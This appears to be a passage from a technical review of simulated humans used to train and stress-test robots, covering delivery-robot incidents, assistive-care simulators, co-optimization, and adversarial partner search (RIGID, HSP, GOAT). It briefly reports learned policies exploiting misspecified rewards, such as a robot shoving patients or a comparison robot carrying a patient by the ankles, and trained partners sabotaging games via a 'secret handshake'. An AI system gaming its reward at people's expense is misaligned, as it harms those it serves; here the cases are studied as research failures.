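The robot needed the most takeovers on the pavements, although the central campus was busier. The team blames the robot's inability to detect downward steps, which sometimes led it to try to drive off the kerb. A better model of people would not have prevented this sensing failure. The counts don't separate the remaining takeovers by cause, so some may have involved people. The trial also provides little evidence about dense crowds, because the robot had only about three people in view on average.

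Recordings of people around robots could improve models of human behaviour. *A Study in Zucker* (2023) observed people sharing indoor spaces with small service robots and suggests that a rule combining distance with time to collision may describe how people respond to the robots more accurately than either measure alone.

### Incidents on streets and pavements

In the most serious recent incident, in October 2026, a delivery robot in Tallinn drove onto a crossing against a red light and collided with a bus. *Delivery Robot Causes Car Accident With Nine Injuries* (Wilkins, 2026) reported nine people hurt. According to The Machine Record's *A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing*, they were standing passengers who fell when the driver braked sharply. Starship, which operates the robot, said the robot had misread the signal because of the night-time lighting, an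 illuminated advertisement and the way the pedestrian and vehicle signals lined up. If so, the cause was a sensing failure and had little to do with predicting pedestrians.

A few weeks earlier, several delivery robots had blocked a pavement in Chicago. ABC7 San Francisco's *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (2026) quotes the operator, Coco, as saying that an error made them all reroute at once as they left their station. The cause appears to have been a fleet management failure.

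In other cases, a robot may have wrongly expected someone to move, but the public accounts don't establish this. KYMA's *Arizona woman sues food delivery robot company for injuries* (2026) describes a lawsuit by a parking attendant who alleges that a Starship robot knocked her down in a university garage in 2023. *Arizona Woman Sues Food Delivery Robot Company* (Cortright, 2026) also reports that a cyclist in New Jersey plans to sue over an alleged collision with a robot. To find the cause, investigators would need to know whether the robot detected the person, what it predicted they would do, and whether its brakes responded in time.

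## Simulated patients for robots that give physical care

A delivery robot that can't predict what a pedestrian will do can usually stop and wait, but a robot that washes or dresses someone has to touch them. A simulated pedestrian can be a disc on a floor plan, whereas a simulated patient needs limbs with weight and joints that bend only so far. The human model also has to determine how the patient moves during contact.

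### The body

How far a person can turn one joint depends on the position of the others. If a simulator gave every joint fixed limits, a robot could push an arm into poses that a real person would find uncomfortable. To prevent this in Assistive Gym, Erickson and colleagues use a neural network trained on motion-capture data to check whether an arm pose is possible. If it isn't, the simulator puts the arm back where it was one step earlier. The robot may lose points for pressing too hard, but nothing in the model represents the pain of an overstretched joint. Each simulated person also has only one impairment, so the robot never trains with anyone who has both a tremor and weak muscles.

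*RCareWorld* (Ye, Xu et al., 2022) bases its simulated patients on clinical measurements of six people with conditions such as stroke, spinal cord injury and cerebral palsy. The measurements include how far each person can move each joint alone and how far a caregiver can move it for them. The simulator also converts clinical grades of muscle strength into maximum forces, although Ye and colleagues acknowledge that the grades are subjective.

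Researchers trained a robot to wipe the arm of a simulated woman with a spinal cord injury, and it succeeded in 99 per cent of simulated trials. With a real person, it succeeded in four out of five trials, not counting failures to detect the position markers. The researchers had matched this person to the simulated woman only by body size, so the result gives little evidence about how the robot would do with someone who has her injury. According to *Physical Twins* (2026), someone also has to fit detailed models by hand to each individual, which is a serious obstacle when disabilities vary so much.

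### Holding still and helping

Erickson and colleagues tested their robots with simulated people who tried to hold still, and with others who were just strong enough to lift their arm and head and did so to help. The table shows how often the best of four robots succeeded with each kind of person.

| Task | Person holds still | Person helps |
|---|---|---|
| Scratching an itch | 54% | 68% |
| Bathing | 24% | 81% |
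| Feeding | 88% | 99% |
| Giving water | 72% | 79% |
| Dressing | 26% | 89% |
| Average | 53% | 83% |

The people who helped had learned to do so by co-optimization, training alongside the robot. Clegg, Erickson and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Collaborate from Simulation for Robot-Assisted Dressing*, describe the method in detail. The training algorithm looks for the two sets of network parameters, θ_H for the human and θ_R for the robot, that together earn the most:

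max over θ_H, θ_R of E[ Σₜ r(sₜ, aₜᴴ, aₜᴿ) ].

Here sₜ is the state of the person, the robot and the garment, and the two a's are the person's and the robot's actions. Both receive the same reward r, which goes up as the sleeve moves along the arm. It goes down when the garment stretches, when the robot or the garment presses on the person, and when the person moves far from a resting pose. The resting-pose term affects how much of the work the person does and which joints they use, and the researchers chose its weights by hand for each task.

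The person's network receives the exact positions of the robot's joints and a description of the person's own impairment. The robot's network does not receive that description, so it has to infer the impairment from how the arm moves and from its force and proximity sensors.

An early version of the reward had no penalty for force on the person, and the robot learned to shove them or stretch the garment against their neck. When the team applied a strong penalty from the start, the robot learned to hold the garment just out of reach and never dressed anyone. The team solved this by training with a weak penalty first and strengthening it later. This raised the share of episodes in which the force stayed below 50 newtons from 9 to 95 per cent with a fully capable person, but only from 33 to 65 per cent with weak people.

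Clegg and colleagues also tested policies trained with a fully capable person on simulated people with impairments. These policies succeeded in every trial when the arm made random involuntary movements, but in only 57 per cent when the elbow had a limited range and 53 per cent when the muscles were weak. Policies trained with weak people succeeded in 99 per cent of comparable trials. When the policy had been trained with a capable person, the impairment was new to the simulated person as well as to the robot. A real person who has lived with a weak arm for years would know better how to use it, so some of these results may overstate the difficulty.

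The high scores after co-optimization call for similar caution, because the simulated person has become skilled at working with this one robot and turns their arm over when the robot needs to scratch the underside. Erickson and colleagues left out the task of lifting an arm back onto the bed because an active person could often do it without the robot. In Clegg and colleagues' simulation, the robot and simulated person put one arm into a hospital gown in about 1.5 seconds, faster than any real patient is likely to manage or want.

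In their physical test, a PR2, a wheeled robot with two arms, dressed the arm of another robot, which tried to hold a fixed pose while imitating a person with involuntary movements. The PR2 succeeded in 18 of 20 trials with a straight arm and in all 20 with a bent one. This is good evidence that the simulated cloth and forces were accurate enough for this task. But the test did not involve a co-optimized person, so it doesn't show how the robot would work with someone who moves to help.

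### Lifting a passive patient or an active one

Two projects from late 2026 simulate the patient in very different ways. *Into My Arms* (Miller, Almheiri and colleagues, 2026) trains a humanoid robot to carry someone from a bed to a wheelchair. The simulated patient is a passive body with 15 joints that can't struggle or object, so any consideration for the patient has to come from the reward. A comparison robot, trained with a more conventional reward, threw the patient through the air or carried them upside down by the ankles. The team's method rewards the robot for keeping its arms and chest close to points on the patient's body that the team chose for comfort.

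To imitate spasms, Miller and colleagues pushed the simulated patient's chest with a random force of 300 to 500 newtons in about a tenth of time steps. In response, the robot learned to hold the patient more tightly and closer to its chest. In the physical test, it replayed movements from the simulation without adjusting them and moved a 15-kilogram mannequin into the wheelchair, though some attempts failed. The robot can't lift much more than 35 kilograms, so it could not yet carry most adults.

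*Learning Robot Policies for Whole-Body Mobility Assistance via Dynamic Human Motion Generation* (Ban, Nagai and colleagues, 2026) simulates a patient who responds to the robot. In one task, the robot puts its arms under a seated patient's armpits and helps them stand. In the other, the patient puts their feet on the robot's footrests and grips a handle, and the robot lifts and carries them somewhere else.

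The team first recorded the movements of six people. For the standing task, a second person played the robot with two sticks for arms, while for the lifting task the participants used the real robot. The team then trained the simulated patient by reinforcement learning with the reward

r = r_style + w_D r_diversity + w_G r_goal.

The style term comes from a network trained to distinguish simulated movements from recorded ones, and it is higher when the network fails to do so. The diversity term rewards different ways of doing the same task, such as standing up sooner or in another posture. The goal term rewards the patient for taking part successfully. Without the style term, patients learned unnatural postures that still earned rewards. The diversity term increased the variation in joint angles between episodes from about 1.7 to 5.2 degrees, with no loss of realism on the team's measure.

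During this training the robot followed a script, and the patient's policy was fixed before the robot's own training began. This avoids one problem with co-optimization, because the patient can't adapt to the finished robot's habits. But the goal term still makes the patient cooperative. The robot also learned by imitating only successful demonstrations, and Ban and colleagues suspect that this gave it too few examples of recovering from an early mistake.

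The trained robot completed 95.7 per cent of the simulated standing tasks and 74.0 per cent of the lifting tasks. To check that the patient was not standing up alone, the team reran 60 successful cases and stopped the robot partway through the lift. The patient never stood up, so the robot's help was necessary.

They also varied the patient's strength. Robots trained only with full-strength patients succeeded in 90.3 per cent of standing tests, compared with 94.0 per cent for those trained only with quarter-strength patients and 95.7 per cent for those trained with both. These differences are only suggestive, because results varied by several percentage points between groups of tests, but they are consistent with the larger differences that Clegg and colleagues found.

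The policy did not transfer directly to the physical robot. In a test with a manikin, the robot's arms often failed to reach the height needed to help someone stand. After further training on five real demonstrations totalling six and a half minutes, the robot helped one able-bodied participant to stand. Ban and colleagues give no success rate for this trial, and they list tests with people who have mobility impairments as future work.

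### A patient who might fall

A robot can also provide physical support without touching the patient. In *Risk-Aware Decision Making for Service Robots to Minimize Risk of Patient Falls*, Sabbagh Novin, Yazdani and colleagues (2020) simulated a robot that brings a walking frame to a hospital patient before they fall. The robot has to predict where the patient is going, then decide where and when to hand over the frame.

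Privacy rules kept the team from using real hospital data, so they generated the patients' paths. They assumed that patients move almost optimally, choosing a path that minimizes

Σₜ ( ‖xₜ − g‖² + λ dₜ ),

where xₜ is the patient's position, g is the goal and dₜ is the squared distance to the nearest support, such as a bed or a chair. A larger λ makes the patient stay closer to furniture. The robot learned to predict movement from these paths, and the simulated patients in the tests moved according to the same learned model.

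The robot tried to reduce both the average fall score and the average over the worst cases. Overall, this worked better than considering only the most likely path or only the average. The improvement was fairly small, which the team attributes to the limited help a walking frame can give.

The assumption that patients move near-optimally is questionable for this task. A patient may be in danger because they are confused, dizzy or in a hurry, and so don't stay close to the furniture. The simulated patient also takes the frame whenever it is within reach. Sabbagh Novin and colleagues suggest modelling the chance that a patient will accept it, but leave this to later work.

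### Real people in virtual reality

*Assistive VR Gym* (Erickson, Gu and Kemp, 2020) describes a way to test a simulated patient against real people without putting them at risk. Participants sat in a real wheelchair or lay on a hospital bed, wearing a headset and holding two controllers. Their movements controlled the head, waist and arms of a simulated body, and a virtual robot tried to help them.

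The team trained eight policies, one for each combination of four tasks and two robots: the PR2 and the Jaco, a single arm that attaches to a wheelchair or stands beside the bed. The simulated people held still during training. Eight able-bodied participants aged 19 to 24 then tried these eight policies and eight revised ones, which the team had developed after early trials with lab members. Each trial lasted 20 seconds.

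| Robot and task | Original policy, simulated people | Original policy, real people | Revised policy, real people |
|---|---|---|---|
| PR2, feeding | 77% | 100% | 100% |
| PR2, drinking | 59% | 75% | 75% |
| PR2, scratching | 35% | 25% | 45% |
| PR2, bathing | 13% | 0% | 0% |
| **PR2, average** | **46%** | **50%** | **55%** |
| Jaco, feeding | 75% | 63% | 45% |
| Jaco, drinking | 32% | 0% | 42% |
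| Jaco, scratching | 48% | 0% | 62% |
| Jaco, bathing | 28% | 0% | 0% |
| **Jaco, average** | **46%** | **16%** | **37%** |

The PR2 and the Jaco had the same average success rate in simulation. With real people, the PR2 did slightly better, but the Jaco's success rate fell by about two thirds. In one failed bathing trial, the PR2 moved away from the person it was supposed to wash, and in one failed scratching trial, the Jaco ended up behind the wheelchair.

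Erickson and colleagues traced these failures mainly to two features of the simulated body. The male and female models each had a fixed height, and neither bent at the waist. Real participants had torsos of different lengths, and they leaned and turned. This put their shoulders and heads in positions that had not occurred in training, so the policies had not learned useful actions for them.

For the revised policies, the team varied torso height over a range of 20 centimetres and started each simulated person with the waist turned or tilted by up to 10 degrees in either direction. The rest of the training stayed the same. With real people, the Jaco's average success more than doubled. On average, participants had disagreed that the original policies helped them successfully, but they agreed that the revised ones did and rated them as safer and more comfortable.

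With simulated people, however, the original and revised policies scored about the same. An engineer who looked only at those scores would have had no reason to prefer the revised policies or suspect a fault in the originals. A simulated test with a wider range of torsos would probably have exposed the fault, but the team did not know that torsos mattered until they watched real people use the system.

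After the revision, success at bathing stayed at zero for both robots. Their average rewards improved, so they seem to have come closer without wiping enough of the arm to count as a success. An unrealistic body can't be the whole explanation, because bathing had also gone badly in simulation. The Jaco's success at feeding fell from 63 to 45 per cent, but its average reward hardly changed. With eight trials, the drop amounts to one or two people, so it may be chance. The figures of 42 and 45 per cent are best treated as approximate, because eight trials can't produce exactly those percentages if each counts as a success or a failure.

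Two other details make the comparison less clear. Participants practised each task with a revised policy first, which may have prepared them better for the revised policies than for the originals. They could also move towards the robot, which may be why the PR2 fed real people more successfully than simulated ones, much as the human players in Overcooked made up for their partners' habits. The same robot would be less successful at feeding someone who can't lean forward to reach the spoon.

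### Tremor, spasms, fatigue, pain and refusal

The participants in virtual reality were young and able-bodied, so the study could not test how the robots would handle the conditions that make people need care. Simulated patients have some of these conditions in simplified form.

Tremor is the easiest to add. In Assistive Gym, the simulator shifts a joint's target angle by up to 20 degrees, alternating direction at every step. At ten steps a second, the joint shakes at a regular five cycles per second. Clegg and colleagues used random noise instead, and robots that had never trained with it succeeded every time. But random noise largely averages out, so this doesn't show that the robots could cope with a sudden jerk that moves the arm somewhere else.

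Researchers have had more trouble simulating larger movements. Hao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Force-Modulated Visual Policy for Robot-Assisted Dressing with Arm Motions*, had to train their dressing robot on simulated people who kept their arms still, because the simulator became unstable when cloth touched a moving arm. They then collected 192 trials with eight real people who moved their arms, and used this data to improve the robot's policy.

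In the final test, 12 people aged 21 to 39 acted out large arm movements while the robot put a sleeve on them. The movements were meant as a stress test for tremor, spasticity and changes of posture. The improved policy covered 85 per cent of the arm's length on average, and participants rated it above two earlier methods. This is good evidence that the robot can follow a moving arm, but weaker evidence that it can handle spasticity, in which a muscle resists being stretched, usually more strongly the faster it is moved. Neither an acted movement nor Miller and colleagues' push to the chest reproduces that resistance. *Dressing in Motion* (2026) still describes robots as limited in their ability to adapt to a moving arm in real time.

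Most people in the first round of Hao and colleagues' study had tired arms by the end, so the team limited the final test to 22 trials each. Simulated patients don't tire in this way. In Clegg and colleagues' model, for example, the simulator sets a person's strength at the start of a six-second episode and never lowers it.

The simulators represent pain only indirectly, through penalties or limits on force. Assistive Gym penalizes forces above 10 newtons near where the person needs help, and Hao and colleagues stopped a trial at 18 newtons. Ye and colleagues adjusted their range to what their one real participant found comfortable, up to 20 newtons. A single limit is reasonable for safety, but it can't represent a sore shoulder that hurts at a much lighter touch.

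Refusal is the hardest of these to obtain from co-optimization, because a simulated patient who pulls away usually lowers its own reward along with the robot's. The closest result came from Clegg and colleagues' strong force penalty, which led the person and the robot to avoid each other, and the team treated that as a training failure. Yet a real patient may have good reasons to refuse, such as wanting to wash later or preferring a human caregiver. Hao and colleagues' participants could ask to end a trial, but training with simulated patients who never ask doesn't teach a robot to check whether a patient wants to stop. Erickson and colleagues acknowledge that even their revised policies assume a cooperative person. Two later methods, PALM and RIGID, use more varied or deliberately difficult patients.

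### Trials with disabled people

Disabled people have tried some assistive robots, but the trials mostly tested parts of the technology other than learned policies. In *Kiri-Spoon* (2025), five care-home residents tried a new spoon on a feeding robot. Three were quadriplegic, and the other two had limited arm mobility or arm spasms. The robot scooped food along a pre-programmed path, so the trial tested the spoon rather than a learned policy.

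*Robot-Assisted Social Dining as a White Glove Service* (2026) describes a longer trial of FEAST, a feeding system. Its developers first asked 21 disabled people what they needed, then tested the robot for five days at home with two community researchers. Users could change the robot's behaviour by speaking or typing, which let them state preferences that a simulated patient might not have had. The paper also reports that real-world tests of feeding robots have generally had good results for safety and comfort, but that they remain expensive, complex and hard to adapt.

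In *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (2026), ten adults with paralysis told a kitchen robot how close it should come and how it should signal to them. A hidden operator controlled the robot's arm, and the researchers left out feeding and direct handovers. The study can therefore help designers decide how a robot should approach and signal to people with paralysis, but it can't show whether a policy trained with simulated patients would touch them safely. *Embodiment Meets Environment* (2026) describes learned models for physical care as still too immature to use as a comparison, because too little training data exists.

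## Training against varied and deliberately difficult simulated people

A robot that has practised with only one kind of patient may fail with another kind. To prevent this, engineers can train it with a varied population of simulated people, or search for the simulated people it handles worst and add them to the training. Researchers have tested both methods mainly on a robot arm that scratches an itch and in the cooking game Overcooked.

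Ordinary training looks for the best response to a single human model. With a population P of human models, it looks for the policy with the highest average return,

π̂ = argmax_π E_{h∼P} [ J(π, h) ].

A robot benefits more from training against varied people if it can tell them apart. In the doorway example described earlier, pushing through earned 1 point if the person yielded and lost 10 if they didn't, while waiting always earned 0.5. Suppose half the simulated people always yield and the other half yield 80 per cent of the time. If the robot can't tell the two groups apart, pushing through earns −0.1 on average, so it learns to wait for everyone. If it can, perhaps because the second group are looking at their phones, it can go first with the people who always yield and wait for the others, which earns 0.75 on average.

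### Recognising a new patient

He and colleagues designed PALM (Prediction-based Assistive Latent eMbedding) in 2022 to give a robot this ability. In their main task, the robot has to scratch an itch on a simulated person's arm. Only the person knows where the itch is, so the robot has to infer it from how they move.

PALM trains three neural networks together. The first reads what the robot observed and how the person moved over the last four time steps, and compresses this into a summary z of four numbers. The second uses z to predict the person's next movement. The third is the robot's policy, which uses z and the current observation to choose how to help. To make the summary informative, training reduces

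L = ‖ D(z) − a ‖² + c · KL( q(z) ‖ N(0, I) ),

where D(z) is the predicted movement and a is the actual one. In the second term, KL measures how far the distribution of summaries, q(z), is from a standard bell curve, and the constant c sets how much this matters. Keeping the two close encourages similar summaries for people who move alike.

The prediction error depends only on movements the robot can observe, so PALM can keep learning with a new person without being told how well it is doing. In the tests, it collected 25 attempts with each new person, about 150 seconds of interaction, and then adjusted its networks in one to five small steps.

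He and colleagues also tried a simpler task, in which a two-jointed robot arm moves a person, represented by a point, to a target that only the person knows. The person pushes at right angles to the target's direction, so the robot can work out the direction from the force. The training targets lay in three quarters of a circle, and the test targets lay in the remaining quarter. For the itch task, the team divided the person's arms into four areas and kept one for the tests. The table gives each robot's reward relative to an oracle's, which would score 1.

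| Task | PALM, familiar people | PALM, unfamiliar people | PALM, unfamiliar people after adapting | Plain network, familiar people | Plain network, unfamiliar people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 0.72 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.62 | 0.27 |
| Itches along a line | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.79 | 0.25 |
| Itches anywhere in an area | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| The same, with more and less active people | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.16 |

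The plain network also has a memory of recent steps, but it chooses actions directly, without learning to predict the person. PALM did better than the plain network with unfamiliar people in every task, though its score in the first task fell by about half. The gains from adapting were small and exceeded the variation between training runs only in the last task.

It is less clear that predicting movements helped. When He and colleagues removed the prediction term but kept the rest of the design, the score with unfamiliar people fell from 0.38 to 0.30 in the reaching task. It hardly changed in the itch tasks, and along the line it rose slightly, from 0.48 to 0.50.

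PALM also had less of an advantage in a bathing task. He and colleagues suggest that a robot can succeed there just by keeping contact with the forearm, if the simulated person turns the arm to help, as it had learned to do through co-optimization. No real person tried PALM in this study. Its designers expect it to fail with someone who works against it, because it has no safe behaviour to fall back on.

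### Partners who want something else

Everyone in PALM's population wants the robot to succeed at its task. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* drops the equivalent assumption in Overcooked, since a real player may care about something other than the score. In one of its kitchens, the pair can cook onion soup or tomato soup. Onion soup earns more because the tomatoes are further away, but a player might still prefer to make tomato soup.

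A standard method called fictitious co-play prepares an agent for different partners by training it with several self-play agents and earlier, less skilled versions of them. In one simulated kitchen, all those partners learned to cook onion soup, so the final agent did too. When its partner put tomatoes in a pot, the agent added onions and ruined the soup.

The proposed alternative is hidden-utility self-play, or HSP. It gives each training partner a private reward,

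R_w = w · φ,

where φ records events such as picking up an onion or delivering a soup, and the weights w set how much the partner likes or dislikes each one. The researchers drew many sets of weights at random, trained a partner for each, and discarded partners that behaved alike. Half of the final pool of 36 partners came from this process, and the other half played for the ordinary score. The agent then trained with the whole pool.

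With a scripted partner that only put tomatoes into pots, the HSP agent scored 277.9, compared with 15.6 to 23.3 for agents trained by three earlier methods. The researchers made sure this exact partner was not in the pool, but the pool probably included others that liked tomatoes.

Sixty volunteers, divided among five kitchens, then played with the agents. They first played freely and ranked the agents by helpfulness, clearly preferring the HSP agent. When they played for points in the tomato kitchen, the HSP agent correctly added a tomato to a partly filled pot of tomatoes 1.41 times on average, which the other agents never did. It also put the wrong ingredient in such a pot less often than the other agents did.

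In tests with cloned humans in three onion-only kitchens, HSP did about as well as the best earlier method in two kitchens and only slightly better in the third, so these tests would have missed most of this benefit. Testing an agent with a clone that rarely does anything unusual can't show whether the agent copes with unusual people.

The researchers prove that, for any fixed way of playing, some private reward would make it the partner's best choice. The proof doesn't cover players who adapt, as real players do. It also doesn't specify which events belong in φ, so an engineer has to choose them. If nobody thinks to include a patient's wish to do part of the washing themselves, no simulated patient will have that wish.

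### New partners in new kitchens

A household robot has to work with a new person in a new room. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* therefore varies both. Its method, CECP, first trains several self-play agents across a large range of computer-generated kitchens. A final agent then trains in those kitchens with six of these agents, each at an early, middle and late stage of training. Like PALM, the final agent also learns to make predictions, but it predicts the next state of the whole kitchen, which depends partly on what its partner does.

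A simple game shows why varying both partners and locations in training can matter. Two players earn a reward only if they go to the same one of two locations. Agents that trained with varied partners but fixed locations failed when the locations moved. A self-play agent that trained with varied locations handled new ones well but did worse with a new partner. When both the partner and the locations were new, it scored about half as much as the CECP agent.

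In the human study, 73 people each played one game with each of six agents in one of two kitchens, Coordination Ring or Counter Circuit. The CECP agent earned the highest scores, although it had never trained in either kitchen and four of the other five agents had. People also rated it more adaptable and less frustrating, and said it got in their way less.

The agent seems to estimate how skilled its partner is. In one situation in Coordination Ring, it is holding an onion. The nearer pot needs two more onions and the farther pot needs one. With a well-trained partner, the agent tends to use the nearer pot, leaving the partner to bring the last onion. With a less skilled partner, it tends to fill the farther pot so that at least one soup starts cooking. The researchers also read the agent's estimates of human players' skill from its internal activity, and these loosely matched the players'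 own reports of their experience.

More variety among partners isn't always better. The researchers measured how much the partners in each training pool differed in what they chose to do in the same situation. CECP's pool scored 0.299, lower than the pools of three rival methods (0.309, 0.336 and 0.429), yet CECP produced the best agent. CECP also varied the kitchens and predicted the next state, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of partner variety. But it suggests that partners can differ in ways that teach an agent little of use.

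*PopGen* (2026) reports that in Overcooked, a more diverse pool of training partners raised the average score with new simulated partners, but the benefit levelled off beyond four partners. Agents trained by self-play or fictitious co-play scored zero with their worst partners, which is another reason to want some variety.

### Searching for natural movements that cause failure

Even a large population of simulated people may not include the person who would make a robot fail. An engineer could instead train a simulated person to cause failures, but this easily produces unrealistic behaviour. *Realistic adversarial scenario generation via human-like pedestrian model for autonomous vehicle control* (2026) describes an earlier "suicidal pedestrian" whose developers trained it to collide with self-driving cars. A car that fails to avoid such a pedestrian may still be safe around people who try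 to avoid being hit.

He, Erickson and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Assistive Robustness Via the Natural-Adversarial Frontier*, proposed a method called RIGID that looks for difficult people who still move naturally. It starts with a trained robot policy π_R and the simulated person π_H that the robot trained with. It then trains a new simulated person,

π̃_H = argmax_π′ [ −R(π_R, π′) − λ D(π′ ‖ π_H) ].

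Here R is the reward that the robot and the new person earn together, and D measures how much the new person's behaviour differs from the original's. If λ is zero, the new person only tries to make the robot do badly. As λ grows, the new person must move more like the original, with whom the robot does well. Intermediate values of λ give the most useful cases, where the movements look natural and the robot still fails.

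To estimate D, He and colleagues train another network, called a discriminator, to distinguish the original person's movements from the new person's. The original's movements come from 40 recorded episodes, which total about ten minutes of interaction. A simulated person's naturalness is the share of their movements that the discriminator wrongly classifies as the original's. The harm a simulated person causes is the robot's loss of reward, rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

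Each value of λ gives one simulated person, plotted as one point on a graph of harm against naturalness. Naturalness tends to jump as λ rises, so RIGID first tests widely spaced values and then adds more around the largest jump. A curve through the outermost points shows the most harm the search found at each level of naturalness. The area under the curve summarises this in one number, and a smaller area means a more robust robot.

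The original robot succeeded almost every time with its usual partner, but RIGID found many failures at naturalness scores between 0.4 and 0.8. In some of them, the robot struck parts of the body it should not have touched, such as the head. He and colleagues then picked the most harmful simulated people with naturalness between 0.2 and 0.8 and continued training the original robot, using these people in 15 per cent of encounters. The table compares the retrained robot with three others.

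| Training | Area under the curve | Success with ordinary simulated people |
|---|---|---|
| One simulated person | 0.630 | 100% |
| Three varied simulated people | 0.584 | 83% |
| PALM | 0.668 | 95% |
| One simulated person, then the failures RIGID found | 0.473 | 100% |

Retraining reduced the area by a quarter without reducing ordinary success. He and colleagues write that existing methods for making robots robust also reduced the area, but in their table PALM, one of those methods, has a larger area than ordinary training. The difference is small and may be due to chance, because the search depends on random starting points and only approximates the true curve. Either way, these figures give no reason to think that PALM made the robot more robust in this test.

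### Comparing the search with real people

To check that RIGID finds failures people could really cause, He and colleagues had eight newcomers play the patient in virtual reality with two versions of the robot. The newcomers first watched a few successful episodes. Then one of the researchers, acting as an expert, tried to make the robot collide.

All the human encounters fell below RIGID's curves, meaning that for each one the search had found behaviour that the discriminator scored as at least as natural and that did more harm. The expert also found the robot with the larger area easier to break. Holding out an arm was enough to send it into an unstable spin. This agrees with the measure, though it is one person's impression of two robots.

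Another 15 people compared RIGID's movements with those of the newcomers, in pairs that the discriminator had scored as about equally natural. They didn't see a large difference in how closely the two resembled the original simulated person. In two studies with five people each, movements with a higher harm score looked more dangerous, and those with a higher naturalness score looked more like the original.

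The discriminator has no memory, so it judges each moment separately. A person might offer an arm, pull it back and offer it again, and every pose would look natural even if the sequence was very unusual. RIGID may also miss failures that depend on timing, and He and colleagues acknowledge that it mostly finds failures that depend on position.

### Keeping a difficult partner cooperative

The cooking game Overcooked makes the search for difficult partners harder, because a partner can always ruin the score by refusing to cook. Researchers have tried training partners that do well with copies of themselves and badly with everyone else. Some of these partners learned a secret handshake and sabotaged the game if the other player didn't give the right response.

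In *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models*, Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues (2025) restrict the search to partners who already know how to cooperate. They build on GAMMA, a method that Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*. GAMMA uses a generative model that compresses a player's style into 16 numbers and can turn any 16 numbers into a partner. Numbers that fall between those of two trained partners produce a style between theirs, so a few trained partners can supply a practically unlimited variety of new ones.

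In Chaudhary and colleagues' method, GOAT, another network chooses the 16 numbers. It can search among the partners that the model is able to produce, but it can't change the model to create a saboteur. The search looks for the partner P with the highest regret,

regret = V(P, P) − V(P, C),

where V(P, P) is the score of two copies of the partner and V(P, C) is the partner's score with the agent in training. If two copies score 100 together and one of them scores only 40 with the agent, the regret is 60, so the agent has something to learn. A partner that stands in a corner scores nothing with a copy of itself, so its regret can't be above zero.

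Searching only for the lowest score kept producing unhelpful partners, including one that stood still in a corner. The resulting agent did worse than the GOAT agent in a test with a cloned human model. Choosing partners by regret led the search to new partners, because a partner stopped being useful once the agent had learned to work with it.

Forty people then played with the GOAT agent and five others in two kitchens. In the harder kitchen, Multi-Strategy Counter, a soup can contain onions or tomatoes, and a wrong ingredient may ruin it. The GOAT agent scored 38 per cent more there than the best earlier agent, which came from GAMMA. In the other kitchen, Counter Circuit, the two agents' scores did not differ significantly (p = 0.35).

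In their 2025 study, Chaudhary and colleagues suggest that both agents were close to the best possible score in Counter Circuit. Liang and colleagues' results make this less certain, because adding human data to a GAMMA agent raised its score with people in that kitchen from 81 to 91. The 2025 study did not include that version of the agent.

Another weakness of regret is that the search is unlikely to choose a beginner as a training partner, because two beginners score little together. Yet about half of the participants in the GAMMA study described themselves as new to Overcooked. The measure would also need changing for physical care, since two copies of a patient can't wash each other. An engineer could compare the robot in training with the best robot for that patient, but would have to train that best robot first.

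### What robustness costs

Training a robot for difficult people may make it do worse with everyone else. In the itch task, training with three varied simulated people reduced success under ordinary conditions from 100 to 83 per cent, and training with PALM reduced it to 95 per cent. PALM trained the robot for itches anywhere on both arms, but the test used only two spots, so part of that drop came from flexibility the test didn't require.

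HSP lost much less performance. When people in the tomato kitchen cooked onion soup, the dish the other agents were adapted to, the HSP agent scored 340.3. The best of the others scored 343.65, about one per cent more, and the other two scored slightly less than HSP. RIGID's retraining did not measurably reduce success. Both methods kept plenty of ordinary partners in the training, which may be why they lost so little. In Counter Circuit, an HSP agent did worse when its training pool contained only partners with private preferences.

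Another drawback is that PALM's scores with familiar people fell from 0.75 to 0.34 as the population became more varied. The robot had to work out more about each person in the same short time, and its summary was evidently not good enough to make up for this. A real robot could ask where the itch is, which would probably help more than a better summary.

These methods also need more computing. Each RIGID curve required training 54 simulated people, which took 648 hours of processor-core time. HSP needed many games in parallel because its partners behaved so differently from one another, and in three of five kitchens training broke down when the researchers ran too few. This computing is a modest burden compared with taking up real patients' time, but an engineer has to repeat it for each new task.

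### Whether simulated variety covers real people

The main objection to all these methods is that they use simulated people to define what counts as varied and natural. A search inside a simulator can't show that its people vary as much as real patients or move like them.

The objection is strongest against RIGID. Its discriminator learned what is natural from one simulated person, who had learned to move by co-optimization. Someone with a strong tremor would probably get a low naturalness score, so the search would treat a common reason for needing care as an unlikely event. The 15 judges don't answer this objection, because they compared movements with the simulated person's and not with a patient's. The eight newcomers had also watched that simulated person and followed instructions to move in a similar way. He and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of naturalness is only as good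 as the simulated human it was learned from.

Liang and colleagues (a different team from *Crowd-Steer*'s) ran a more direct test in Overcooked. They trained agents with simulated partners, with human data or with both, and then had 80 people play with them. The table gives the average scores for five of their nine agents. The simulated partners here came from a method that rewards them for behaving differently from one another.

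| Training partners | Counter Circuit | Multi-Strategy Counter |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated population | 76.2 | 64.0 |
| Generative model of that population | 81.1 | 88.3 |
| Cloned human | 53.5 | 85.3 |
| Generative model of human data | 59.7 | 77.5 |
| Generative model of the population, adjusted with human data | 91.1 | 93.1 |

In the harder kitchen, training with a clone of a few human players prepared the agent better than training with the whole simulated population, which is consistent with the objection. In Counter Circuit, training with the clone worked much worse. This may be partly because the clone was a poor player, since Carroll and colleagues had found that their clones played well below the average human there and sometimes got stuck repeating the same action.

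Without any human data, the generative model raised the score in the harder kitchen from 64.0 to 88.3, which further complicates the objection. It apparently helped because real players' styles often lie between those of the simulated partners. But it can't produce a strategy that is far from all of its examples. Another simulated population never learned to use tomatoes in that kitchen. The agent trained with that population scored 27.1 with people, and a generative model of the same population raised this only to 34.7.

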